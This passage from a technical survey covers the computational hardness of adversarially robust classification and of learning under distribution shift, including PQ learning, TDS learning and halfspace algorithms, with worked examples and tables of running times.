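To see why, suppose an adversary always sets the first bit to 0, and some fast learner still produces a classifier that is right clearly more than half of the time. Someone who can look up values of an unknown function F could then build training examples from F, run the learner, and test its classifier on new strings with the first bit set to 0. If F is the pseudorandom function, the classifier does well. If F is truly random, its value at a new string is a random bit independent of the training data, so c gives no information about b and the classifier is right half of the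 time. They could therefore use the test score to tell the two kinds of function apart, which no fast algorithm can do. So although a classifier that tolerates 1,000 flipped bits exists, no fast learner can find one that tolerates a flip of just the first bit.

Degwekar and colleagues also cover the case where running the robust classifier, not just finding it, takes too much computation. They replace F_k with a function that no fast algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing. A random function has this property, so the result needs no cryptographic assumption.

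### Directions hidden from statistical queries

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) introduced the idea of revealing the label in one fragile coordinate. Its lower bound requires no unproven assumption, but it covers only algorithms in the *statistical query* (SQ) model. Such an algorithm submits a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution with an error of at most τ. It has no access to individual examples. Simulating T queries takes about T/τ² examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent fit the model, but nearest-neighbour classification does not.

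The construction starts from two distributions on a line that are hard to tell apart by averages. In the simplest case, the first puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1, and the second puts 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of −√3 and √3. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like the standard normal distribution, so any polynomial of degree 3 or less has the same average under all three. Yet every point of the first is more than 0.7 away from every point of the second. Distributions with more points can match the first m moments, while the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

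Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn hide these distributions along k perpendicular directions, chosen at random in n-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, inputs with label 0 follow the first distribution and inputs with label 1 follow the second, both slightly blurred. Along all other directions, every input is normally distributed. The gaps in the k directions add up, so the two classes are about √(k/m) apart, and a learner with unlimited time can find a robust classifier from a number of examples proportional to n.

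A query is useful only if its function responds to roughly the right directions, and each query can test only a tiny share of the exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices. An SQ learner therefore needs a number of queries exponential in a power of n, even if the answers are extremely precise. Adding a coordinate that equals 0 for one label and a small number ρ for the other makes the task easy when inputs are not perturbed, but an adversary who can move inputs by slightly more than ρ can remove this difference.

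The SQ bound leaves open whether some other kind of algorithm could succeed. The few known fast algorithms for problems with exponential SQ bounds work by solving linear equations over finite fields, and that approach doesn't seem to apply to real-valued data like this. A more serious limitation is that the perturbations are small. The inputs have length about √n, but the robust classifier tolerates only perturbations of constant length, or slightly less than √(log n) with a weaker lower bound.

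### Strings that only look random

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried to remove both limitations in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one. In their task, one class is random strings and the other is generator outputs. With 500-bit seeds and 1,000-bit strings, fewer than one string in two billion is within 100 bit flips of a generator output. A classifier that checks whether an input is within 50 flips of an output therefore still classifies strings from either class correctly after 50 flips, but no fast algorithm can compute it.

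To make a fast classifier possible, the paper uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which is based on a product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognize the generator's outputs, but doing so without them is as hard as deciding which numbers are squares modulo the product, a standard problem in number theory. As before, a coordinate that reveals the label makes the clean task easy.

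Degwekar and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. With the primes, the classifier can quickly recognize an intact output but not an altered one, so it has to try every way of undoing the adversary's flips. There are about 166 million ways to flip three bits of a 1,000-bit string and about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten. The classifier is therefore fast only for a constant number of flips, not for the large perturbations stated in the 2018 paper. Adding an error-correcting code fixes this, as in the secret-key task.

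### Hard robust tasks give cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a fast robust classifier exists for some task, but a single efficient adversary defeats every fast learner. If this adversary alters the inputs of each class, the two resulting distributions barely overlap, since the robust classifier separates them. Yet no fast algorithm can tell them apart, because it could then classify the altered inputs. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function, provided a fast algorithm can sample from them. One-way functions are enough for secret-key encryption, and tasks with certain further properties also yield a weak form of public-key encryption.

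Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying images led to public-key encryption. They therefore suggest that for natural tasks with a robust classifier, a fast learner probably exists but nobody has found it yet. The theorem supports this view only partly, because its definition of hardness requires a single adversary that defeats all fast learners and finds the perturbations quickly. If every fast learner fails, but against a different adversary each time, the task is still hard in practice and the theorem yields no cryptography.

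### Halfspaces and quadratic rules

These tasks are artificial. For classes that people actually use, how hard robust learning is computationally depends largely on whether a learner can find the worst perturbation of a single input. This is easy for a halfspace. If the weights are w and the adversary can change an input by at most γ in the p-norm, the worst perturbation moves the score w·x toward the wrong label by γ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A halfspace is therefore robust on an input if its score has the right sign and an absolute value greater than γ‖w‖_q, which is the classical *margin* condition.

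*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning halfspaces when one of them has zero robust error and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to a fixed amount. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extends this to any perturbation sets U(x) that have a fast *separation oracle*, a procedure that checks whether a point z belongs to U(x) and, if not, returns a hyperplane between z and the set. The learner runs the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for convex problems. For each candidate weight vector w, it looks for a perturbed training example that w misclassifies and uses it to discard part of the space of weights. The perturbation sets need not be convex, because a halfspace that is correct on a whole set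 is also correct on its convex hull, so an oracle for the hull is enough.

Some such oracle is also necessary, because Montasser and colleagues show that a fast way to compute a halfspace's robust loss on single examples gives a fast approximate separation oracle. For symmetric convex perturbations, proper learners succeed on halfspaces, though they can fail in general, because the halfspaces' robust losses have VC dimension at most n + 1. One RERM call on a moderate sample is enough, with no majority vote.

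Quadratic threshold functions, which output the sign of a degree-2 polynomial, are harder to learn robustly. If one of them fits the clean data perfectly, a linear program can find one that does, because the polynomial is linear in its coefficients. If an adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε, the learner must maximize a quadratic polynomial over a cube. This problem is NP-hard, and it includes splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

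Awasthi and colleagues get around this with a convex relaxation. Their procedure either finds a damaging perturbation of size at most Cε√(log n), for some constant C, or proves that none of size ε exists. If some quadratic rule is perfectly robust at reach ε, a learner can use this procedure to find a quadratic rule that is robust at reach ε/(C√(log n)).

The hardness of checking robustness at one input does not prove that some loss of reach is unavoidable, because a constant classifier is robust on a single input and easy to find. Awasthi and colleagues instead construct on the order of n² labelled points such that any quadratic rule that is robust on them must be close to a given polynomial. Whether a learner succeeds on these points then reveals the answer to the hard maximization problem. Under standard complexity assumptions, no fast learner that outputs a quadratic rule can keep the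 loss of reach below some fixed power of log n. If no loss is allowed, no such learner can achieve even a robust error just under 1/4.

#### When labels are noisy

Halfspaces can still be learned robustly in polynomial time when each label is flipped independently with the same probability, below 1/2. Montasser and colleagues do this for every p-norm by minimizing a convex loss whose slopes depend on the noise rate. The learned halfspace is robust to perturbations of size up to (1 − c)γ, for any constant c > 0.

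With arbitrary label noise, learning a halfspace that does even slightly better than random guessing is NP-hard even without an adversary, according to *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025). *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) therefore relaxes the goal. For example, the learner may have to be robust only to perturbations of size up to 0.9γ, with error at most 1.1 times the lowest robust error for perturbations of size up to γ, plus ε. The inputs lie in the unit ball of the norm used to measure the perturbations.

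The algorithm uses an online learner that sees examples one at a time and makes at most M mistakes if some halfspace classifies them all correctly with margin γ.

1. Run the online learner on the examples collected so far, starting with none.
2. Pick a random training example that the resulting halfspace gets wrong, and add it to the collection. If the halfspace is not yet good enough, at least one in eleven of these examples is one that the best halfspace gets right.
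3. If every pick is of this kind, the online learner must reach a good halfspace within M + 1 picks, or it would exceed its mistake limit.
4. The chance of such a lucky run falls exponentially with M, so repeat the procedure 2^O(M) times and keep the best result.

For a fixed p of at least 2, M is of order 1/γ², and the running time is 2^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial in n/ε. When the adversary can change every coordinate by γ (p = ∞), M has an extra factor of log n, and the running time is n^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial in 1/ε. With n = 3,072, γ = 0.5 and the constants in the exponents set to 1, the leading factor is 2⁴ = 16 for fixed p and 3,072⁴, about 9 × 10¹³, for p = ∞.

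In *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for p = ∞, a proper learner can't do much better. Under the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly states that even approximately solving a standard logic problem takes exponential time, the exponent of n must be of order 1/γ², at least if the permitted loss of reach is small enough. Per-coordinate perturbations, the usual model for images, are therefore harder for proper learners to handle than Euclidean ones. The paper leaves open exactly how much computation improper learners need.

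The table collects the results that hold for every input distribution.

| Class and labels | Perturbations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, one perfectly robust | Any set with a fast separation oracle | Polynomial, at full reach |
| Halfspaces, random label flips | Any p-norm | Polynomial, at slightly smaller reach |
| Halfspaces, arbitrary noise, exact goal | None, or any p-norm with p ≥ 2 | Intractable |
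| Halfspaces, arbitrary noise, relaxed goal, proper | p-norm, fixed p ≥ 2 | 2^O(1/γ²) · poly(n/ε) |
| Halfspaces, arbitrary noise, relaxed goal, proper | Per coordinate | n^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε), with a nearly matching lower bound |
| Quadratic rules, one perfectly robust, proper | Per coordinate | Polynomial if the reach shrinks by a factor of order √(log n), intractable at full reach |

### Gaussian inputs

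Results from 2025 and 2026 show that much of the extra computation is unnecessary if the input distribution is known to be well behaved. For inputs from a standard Gaussian in n dimensions, a classical agnostic learner for halfspaces fits a polynomial to the labels and outputs its sign. It takes time n^Õ(1/ε²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors, and comes within ε of the best clean error, but small perturbations may change the predictions of the classifier it outputs. For example, with ε = 0.1 it could output a rule like the sign of the product of 100 coordinates. About 55% of inputs lie within 0.01 of that rule's boundary, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace through the origin.

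Lange and Vasilyan fix this for halfspaces without noticeably increasing the running time. They restrict the polynomial so that random noise seldom changes its sign, then correct the labels of points that disagree with most of the points around them. The correction step erases any region much thinner than the distance the adversary can move a point, such as the band between two close parallel boundaries, so the method doesn't extend to richer classes.

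Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan solved the general case in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026). Their algorithm competes with every rule for which, at every distance r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within r of the boundary. K is a constant for halfspaces and balls, of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, and of order n^(1/4) for convex sets in n dimensions.

The natural approach would be to look for a polynomial that fits the labels and varies little within distance r of a typical input. But computing how much a polynomial varies over a ball is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a, and require that Q rises at least as fast in a as it can change in any direction of x. Moving from x to a point x + z at distance at most r then can't change Q by more than raising or lowering a by r. It follows that

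Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x + z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

The gap between the outer two values is easy to compute and limits how much the polynomial can vary near x. The requirement is convex, so a fast solver can enforce it. But the requirement holds only approximately and on average, so the algorithm smooths Q before turning it into a classifier.

The resulting classifier has clean error at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest clean error among the rules it competes with. A fraction of the inputs on the order of Kr lies within distance r of its boundary, and its robust error is at most the sum of its clean error and this fraction. If Kr is at most of order ε, the running time is n^Õ(K²/ε²). This matches the SQ lower bound for agnostic learning without robustness, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so robustness adds almost nothing to the computing time in this setting.

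However, even without robustness, the running time for halfspaces with n = 100 and ε = 0.1 is about 100¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants. The error guarantee also includes the term of order Kr even when a classifier with no robust errors exists, so for large perturbations the guaranteed error can be far above the best achievable robust error.

### From one distribution to adaptation

Robust adaptation includes the case of zero shift, so these lower bounds also apply to it if they still hold when the learner gets extra unlabelled inputs. The bound for the secret-key task still holds, because the task is hard for any polynomial number of labelled examples and the learner could label the extra inputs itself, since the first bit of a clean input is its label.

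Another construction by Degwekar and colleagues shows that even complete knowledge of both domains may not help. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can use linear algebra to work out the code from a moderate number of examples, then classify clean inputs and generate unlimited new labelled examples. But if an adversary adds random noise, telling the classes apart would solve *learning parity with noise*, which cryptographers believe is hard. A fast robust classifier exists for up to about √m flipped bits in strings of length m, but it uses secret information about how the code was made.

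The efficient algorithms can also be used for adaptation. If covariate shift holds with a density ratio of at most B, and some halfspace is perfectly robust on the source, the RERM algorithm of Montasser and colleagues achieves a robust target error of at most ε in polynomial time. It needs on the order of Bn/ε source examples, up to logarithmic factors. If the target inputs are Gaussian, the learner of Lange and colleagues can perform the second step of the pseudo-label method. With a clean classifier that errs on a fraction η of the target, the final robust error is at most opt + 2η + ε plus a term of order Kr.

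### Why this says little about a given image dataset

Computational hardness of learning is a property of a family of tasks, because for any single dataset with a fast robust classifier, a program that simply prints that classifier is a fast learner. The secret-key result covers a family with one task per key, and it means that no fast learner works for typical keys. A collection of photographs doesn't come with a family of alternative datasets, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

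Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question about their thesis is whether robust learning is also hard for natural distributions, and they note that there is no consensus on what a natural distribution of images would be. They cite human vision as evidence that robust classifiers for images exist. Diakonikolas and colleagues call the cryptographic tasks artificial because they don't correspond to natural classes. The hardness results for halfspaces and quadratic rules concern natural classes, but they also rely on specially constructed data.

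Experiments can't easily settle the matter either. The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified nearly all training images even under attack, so the obstacle was not fitting the training set robustly. That doesn't rule out a computational barrier. In the secret-key task, a learner can avoid all robust errors on the training set by storing every training string x with its label, decoding each altered input and looking up the answer. But on new inputs with the first bit erased, this learner does no better than chance.

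## The computing cost of detecting and handling shift

A learner can avoid many of the errors that a shift causes by declining to answer on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for this approach that holds whether the target inputs come from any distribution or an adversary chooses them one by one, however far they are from the source inputs. The guarantee needs only a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm is known to achieve it for some very simple classes. Results from 2026 show that a single decision about the whole target, rather than one for each input, is no easier to compute.

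### Abstaining on individual inputs

The learner outputs a classifier h and a *selector*, which accepts each input for h to label or rejects it, leaving it unlabeled. The learner needs the option to reject because source labels may carry no information about the target. For example, if every source input is the same point, a learner that must label every input can only guess on any other point.

The learner also needs the unlabelled target inputs. If it fixes the selector without them, an adversary who finds one accepted input that h misclassifies can submit it thousands of times, and nearly every answer will be wrong. A learner that sees the target inputs can detect the repetition.

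For example, suppose the class is intervals on a line, with label 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, and every source example has label 0. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring source examples. A learner that rejected every gap would reject nearly every future input, even those from the source. If it has the target inputs, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than k of them and output 0 everywhere else. The true interval lies within one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors on those inputs.

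Goldwasser and colleagues call their model *PQ learning*, after the letters P and Q for source and target. For every source, every target and every labelling rule in the class, the learner must with high probability meet two conditions:

- At most a fraction ε of target inputs are both accepted and misclassified.
- The selector rejects at most a fraction ε of source inputs.

The second condition concerns the source because no learner can guarantee answers on a target that has nothing in common with the source. But it also limits unnecessary rejections on the target. The target rejection rate exceeds the source rejection rate by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. If ε is 1%, rejected inputs whose target-to-source density ratio is 10 or less make up at most 10% of the target.

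Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled source data.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target sample, not counting inputs already rejected.
3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat step 2 until no such c exists.

In the report's first worked example, the source has no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, while the target has 10% of its inputs in a band at each edge of that gap. Suppose h is the threshold 0.5 and ε is 5%. The threshold 0.3 fits the source equally well but disagrees with h on the lower band, so the algorithm rejects everything between 0.3 and 0.5. The threshold 0.7 likewise leads it to then reject everything from 0.5 to 0.7. The algorithm answers correctly on the other 80% of the target.

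The true labelling rule is always a candidate for c, so the algorithm can't stop while h mislabels more than a fraction ε of the target sample. Each round removes more than that fraction, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects an example in its source sample, and its selector combines at most about 1/ε classifiers. A VC argument then shows that it rejects at most a fraction of order d/(εm) of new source inputs, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of source examples. Balancing this against ε gives a rate of √(d/m) for both errors and rejections. With d = 10, a million source labels and a million target inputs, each rate is at most about 2% with 95% confidence.

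#### Why the rate has a square root

Ordinary learning has a much smaller error, of order d/m. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ learning can't match it, and a small example shows why. Suppose the source puts 99% of its mass on one common input and spreads the remaining 1% over 100 rare inputs, while the target is uniform over the rare inputs. Either all labels are 0 or exactly one rare input has label 1, so the VC dimension is 1.

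After m = 10,000 source examples, about 37 of the rare inputs have not appeared in the sample. Suppose no label 1 has appeared either. The learner can reject those 37 inputs, which means rejecting 0.37% of the source, or label them 0, which misclassifies 1% of the target if one of them has label 1. Both rates are of order 1/√m, which is 1%, rather than 1/m, which is 0.01%. Unlimited unlabelled data would not change this choice. In general, PQ learning needs on the order of d/ε² source labels.

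Label noise weakens the possible guarantees. If the best classifier errs on up to a fraction η of each domain, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

#### What an adversary can still do

The guarantee also holds against a powerful adversary. After the learner trains h, the adversary knows h, the source data and the algorithm, and can replace any of the test inputs with arbitrary ones. The learner then sees the altered test set and chooses what to reject. The adversary can't push the error rate above ε, but it can force the learner to abstain. If it alters 30% of the inputs, the learner may reject all of those and up to a further fraction ε.

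Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 copies of it to the test set, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but doesn't use target inputs, had an error rate of 77% on this test set, compared with 0.8% on another in which half the letters were upper-case, unlike those in the training data. A simplified version of the new method, which trains a second model to tell source inputs from target inputs, had low error on both sets while rejecting few source inputs.

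Abstaining can cause harm. Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, warn against using PQ learning to classify faces, because the classifier could abstain mostly on people from groups missing from the training data.

### Reliable learning and the DNF barrier

In step 2, Rejectron has to find the classifier in the class that best fits an artificial dataset, where source examples have the labels h gives them and the remaining target inputs have the opposite labels. Usually no classifier in the class fits all of these labels, so this is an agnostic learning problem, which is intractable even for halfspaces.

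Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker tool, *reliable agnostic learning*, is enough. In this setting, labels can be arbitrary, but the learner must almost never output 1 on an input labelled 0. It must also miss about as few of the 1s as the best classifier in the class that has no false positives. A mirror-image version swaps the two labels.

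Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, turns such a learner into a PQ learner.

1. Fit a classifier c to the source data, and treat the inputs that c labels 0 separately from those it labels 1.
2. On the side labelled 0, mix source examples, with their true labels, and target inputs, all with the artificial label 1. Run the reliable learner on this mixture.
3. The resulting classifier outputs 1 on almost no source inputs whose true label is 0, so the region where it outputs 1 contains very little of the source. Reject that region.
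4. Repeat until the reliable learner finds hardly any more target inputs, then do the same on the other side with the labels exchanged.

The true labelling rule has no false positives on the mixture, because every target input there has label 1. The reliable learner must therefore do about as well as the true rule, which finds exactly the target inputs that c wrongly labels 0. For ε = 0.1, each side needs at most 46 rounds.

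The learner must treat the two sides of c separately. Suppose the class consists of lines through the origin, the source contains only two opposite points u and −u, and the target also contains v and −v. The learner must reject v and −v, but no line through the origin separates them from u and −u. Each side of c contains only one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points.

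Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that a PQ learner yields a reliable learner. Given data with arbitrary labels, their reduction uses the inputs labelled 0 as the source and those labelled 1 as the target. It runs the PQ learner and outputs 1 wherever that learner outputs 1 or abstains. The PQ learner seldom abstains on source inputs and can be made to err on few of them, so false positives are rare. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

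PQ learning appears to lie strictly between ordinary and agnostic learning in computational difficulty. Parity rules, which output 1 when an odd number of chosen bits are 1, are easy to PQ-learn. The learner uses linear algebra to check whether the training data determine an input's label, and abstains if they don't. Agnostic learning of parities is probably hard, because it includes learning parity with noise.

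Conjunctions, which here may require some bits to be 1 and others to be 0, are easy to learn from clean labels but show a gap between that task and reliable learning. A *DNF formula* outputs 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does, as in "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and not x₄". Suppose a DNF formula with s conjunctions, or terms, labels the data. No term has false positives, and one of them covers at least 1/s of the inputs labelled 1. A reliable learner for conjunctions must do about as well as that term, so it does slightly better than guessing, and boosting turns this small advantage into high accuracy.

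A fast PQ learner for conjunctions would therefore give a fast learner for DNF formulas. Researchers have looked for a fast DNF learner since 1984 without success. This is strong evidence, but not a proof, that PQ learning is hard for conjunctions.

### Refusing the whole target

A learner could also give a single verdict on the whole target. *Testable learning with distribution shift*, or *TDS learning*, makes this precise. The learner sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either refuses or outputs a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

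- If it accepts, its classifier has target error at most ε.
- If source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

TDS learning looks much easier than PQ learning, since the learner can refuse at the slightest shift and doesn't have to find out which inputs are responsible for it. A PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner that accepts when the PQ learner's selector rejects few target inputs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, for learners that must handle every source distribution, any fast TDS learner can also be turned into a fast PQ learner.

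If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier has low target error, so the selector can accept every input. The proof deals with the case where the learner rejects.

1. A learner that refuses with noticeable probability can tell source and target apart, because it almost always accepts when its target sample really comes from the source. Suppose that it uses m target inputs, and that its probability of accepting is 0.003 higher when all of them come from the source.
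2. Start with m source inputs and replace them with target inputs one at a time. The acceptance probability falls by 0.003 in total, so some single replacement lowers it by at least 0.003/m on average. Fixing the other m − 1 inputs at suitable values gives a *weak distinguisher*, a test that looks at one input and guesses slightly better than chance which distribution it came from.
3. Use such tests to send each input along a path through a large network of nodes, so that source inputs tend to drift one way and target inputs the other. At each node, run the TDS learner again on the source and target inputs that arrive there.

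Standard boosting would reweight the data instead of dividing it into regions. If the TDS learner accepted a reweighted target, its classifier would be accurate only for that reweighted distribution. In the network, a classifier the learner outputs at a node is accurate on the actual target inputs that reach that node.

The network divides the inputs into three kinds of region. The TDS learner's classifier labels the inputs in regions where the learner accepts. The selector rejects regions that contain almost only target inputs, which excludes few source inputs. In regions that contain almost only source inputs, any output is acceptable because few target inputs fall there.

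The construction is polynomial but impractical. The network's depth is of order m² log(1/ε), where m now counts all the examples the TDS learner uses. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the network has about 460 million levels, ignoring constants.

#### Halfspaces inherit the barrier

The equivalence gives the first hardness results for TDS learning without assumptions on the source. TDS learning halfspaces to error ε is at least as hard as learning an intersection of Θ(1/ε) halfspaces from clean labels on a single distribution. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for learning even an intersection of two halfspaces. Under suitable cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of polynomially many halfspaces requires subexponential time.

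A margin usually makes halfspaces easier to learn, but it doesn't help with TDS learning. Every conjunction is a halfspace, and the distance from any n-bit input to the conjunction's boundary shrinks only polynomially with n. A fast TDS learner for halfspaces with a margin would therefore also handle conjunctions, which would yield a fast learner for DNF formulas.

Despite these results, learning can still be fast under some shifts. For example, halfspaces remain easy to learn when a single halfspace fits both domains and the density ratio between them is bounded. The difficulty arises when an algorithm must certify a classifier, or determine where to trust it, under an arbitrary shift.

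### Structured source distributions

Another way to certify a classifier, based on the classical bound on target error, is to estimate the discrepancy between the domains. The discrepancy compares all pairs of classifiers in the class. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives the first hardness result for computing it. According to Klivans and colleagues, computing the discrepancy can take exponential time even for halfspaces.

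But a learner that has already chosen a classifier h only needs to compare h with the rest of the class. The *localized discrepancy* is how much more often h and f disagree on the target than on the source, for the classifier f in the class that makes this difference largest. In the worked example, the threshold 0.5 has a localized discrepancy of 10%, half the ordinary discrepancy of 20%.

#### Testing one classifier with polynomials

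Chandrasekaran and colleagues test the localized discrepancy efficiently when the source has a known, well-behaved form, such as a standard Gaussian in n dimensions. Their method requires every f in the class, with labels written as 1 and −1, to have two *sandwiching polynomials* of degree at most ℓ. One lies on or below f everywhere, the other on or above it, and the average gap between them over the source is at most ε.

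The test compares the source and target averages of every product of at most ℓ coordinates, with repetition allowed. It does the same for each product times h, whose averages are the *Chow parameters* of h. The learner accepts if each source average nearly matches its target average. Let p be the upper polynomial for f and q the lower one.

1. The disagreement between h and f is (1 − E[hf])/2, so it is enough to show that E[hf] isn't much lower on the target than on the source.
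2. On the target, E[hf] is at least E[hp] − E[p − q], because f lies between q and p.
3. Both averages in this bound are combinations of averages that the test compared, so they have nearly the same values on the source.
4. On the source, E[hp] is at least E[hf] − ε, and E[p − q] is at most ε. The target value of E[hf] is therefore at most about 2ε lower than the source value.

The argument requires no assumption about the target. The number of products and the running time both grow like n^ℓ. For halfspaces and Gaussian source inputs, ℓ is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

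For intersections of k halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues have a much faster test. It requires that neither label is rare under the Gaussian source and that the trained classifier h is also an intersection of halfspaces. If h rarely disagrees with the true rule on the source, the two can disagree only near the boundary of h or far from the origin. The test therefore only checks that few target inputs lie in either region, which takes polynomial time. It also accepts many targets that differ from the source, including some with heavy tails.

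#### Iterative Chow filtering

PQ learning under structured sources is harder because the learner can't expect the accepted part of the target to match the source. Suppose the source is uniform on [−1, 1], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and h is 1 on positive inputs and 0 elsewhere. The selector must accept nearly all of [0, 1], since that interval contains half of the source's probability. But h averages 1 on the accepted target points and 1/2 on the source.

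*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) replaces matching with an upper limit. For every non-negative low-degree polynomial p, the average of h·p over the accepted target inputs must be at most about R times its average over the source, and the same must hold for (1 − h)·p. In the example, R = 2 is enough. Under this condition, the target error on accepted inputs is at most about R times the sum of λ and the source error of h.

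The algorithm looks for a polynomial p that violates the limit. If it finds one, inputs where h·|p| exceeds some cutoff are far more common in the remaining target than in the source. The algorithm rejects these inputs and repeats. Each round removes about R times as much target mass as source mass, so all rounds together remove at most about 1/R of the source. To reject at most a fraction η of the source, the learner sets R to about 1/η.

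The final guarantee is more precise, bounding the error on accepted target inputs by λ_T + (λ_S + opt)/η + ε. Here λ_S and λ_T are the source and target errors of the classifier that attains λ, and opt is the lowest source error in the class. If λ_S, λ_T and opt are all 0.5% and η is 10%, the bound is 10.5% plus ε.

The table lists running times for structured sources. The PQ rows are for constant error and rejection rates. The earlier times in those rows are the previous best, which relied on a more demanding kind of sandwiching polynomial.

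| Guarantee | Class | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | Halfspaces | Gaussian | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| TDS | Degree-2 polynomial rules | Gaussian or random bits | n^Õ(1/ε⁹) |
| TDS | Intersections of k halfspaces, neither label rare | Gaussian | Training: poly(n)·exp(O(k⁵/ε)). Testing: poly(n, k, 1/ε) |
| PQ | Degree-2 polynomial rules | Random bits | Polynomial in n (earlier: 2^O(n)) |
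| PQ | DNF formulas of size s | Random bits | n^O(log² s) (earlier: n^Õ(√s)) |

A running time that is polynomial in n can still have a very large exponent. For PQ learning of halfspaces on Gaussian data, the general theorem requires sandwiching polynomials with an average gap of order εη, so their degree is of order 1/(εη)². If the rates ε and η are both 10%, the exponent is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

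### Asking for labels

A learner can also avoid the hardness results for halfspaces, without any assumption on the source, if it can query the label of any point. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time PQ learner that does this, making all its queries before it has access to the target.

Take a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, and let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The learner queries the labels, 1 or −1, of many random Gaussian points, multiplies each point by its label, and averages the results. By symmetry, this average points in the direction of w, and suitable scaling turns it into an estimate v of w. If v is within γ/3 of w, then v and w give the same label to every input x of length 1 with |v·x| ≥ 2γ/3. The selector accepts these inputs and rejects the others.

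If most source inputs lie very close to the boundary, this selector rejects nearly all of them. To prevent this, the algorithm first spreads the inputs out with a *Forster transform*, which applies a linear map and then rescales each input to length 1. The learner can then accept at least a 1/(4n) share of the remaining source sample in each round. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 2,100 rounds are enough.

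The learner must be able to get labels for artificial points, which is a strong requirement. For example, a random point in pixel space looks like noise, so no annotator could label it.

### A stricter benchmark for noisy labels

When no classifier in the class is perfect, it isn't obvious what target error a learner should aim for. The usual TDS guarantee allows an error of up to λ + opt + ε. Even without shift, λ is 2·opt, so the guarantee becomes 3·opt + ε, which is weaker than the opt + ε of an ordinary agnostic learner.

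Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows how to remove the term opt. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of h is the largest value, over classifiers f in the class, of

(how often h and f disagree on the target) − (source error of f).

The learner can estimate this without target labels. By definition, the classifier f\* that attains λ disagrees with h on the target at most as often as f\* errs on the source, plus the shift multiaccuracy error. Adding the target error of f\*, as in the proof of the classical bound, gives

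target error of h ≤ λ + shift multiaccuracy error of h.

The shift multiaccuracy error is at most the localized discrepancy plus the same error measured on the source. Repeated calls to an agnostic learner can reduce this source term to any desired ε. The target error is then at most λ + localized discrepancy + ε, while the classical approach of minimizing source error adds opt to the bound.

For example, suppose the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, and 30% of source labels are 1. The constant 0 has the lowest source error, 30%. If all target labels are 1, it is always wrong, while λ is 70%, so its target error exceeds λ by exactly opt. A classifier that outputs 1 at random 30% of the time has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0, and its target error here is 70%, equal to λ. Despite this better guarantee, the random classifier does worse when the target labels have the same 30:70 split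 as the source labels, erring on 42% of inputs while the constant 0 errs on only 30%.

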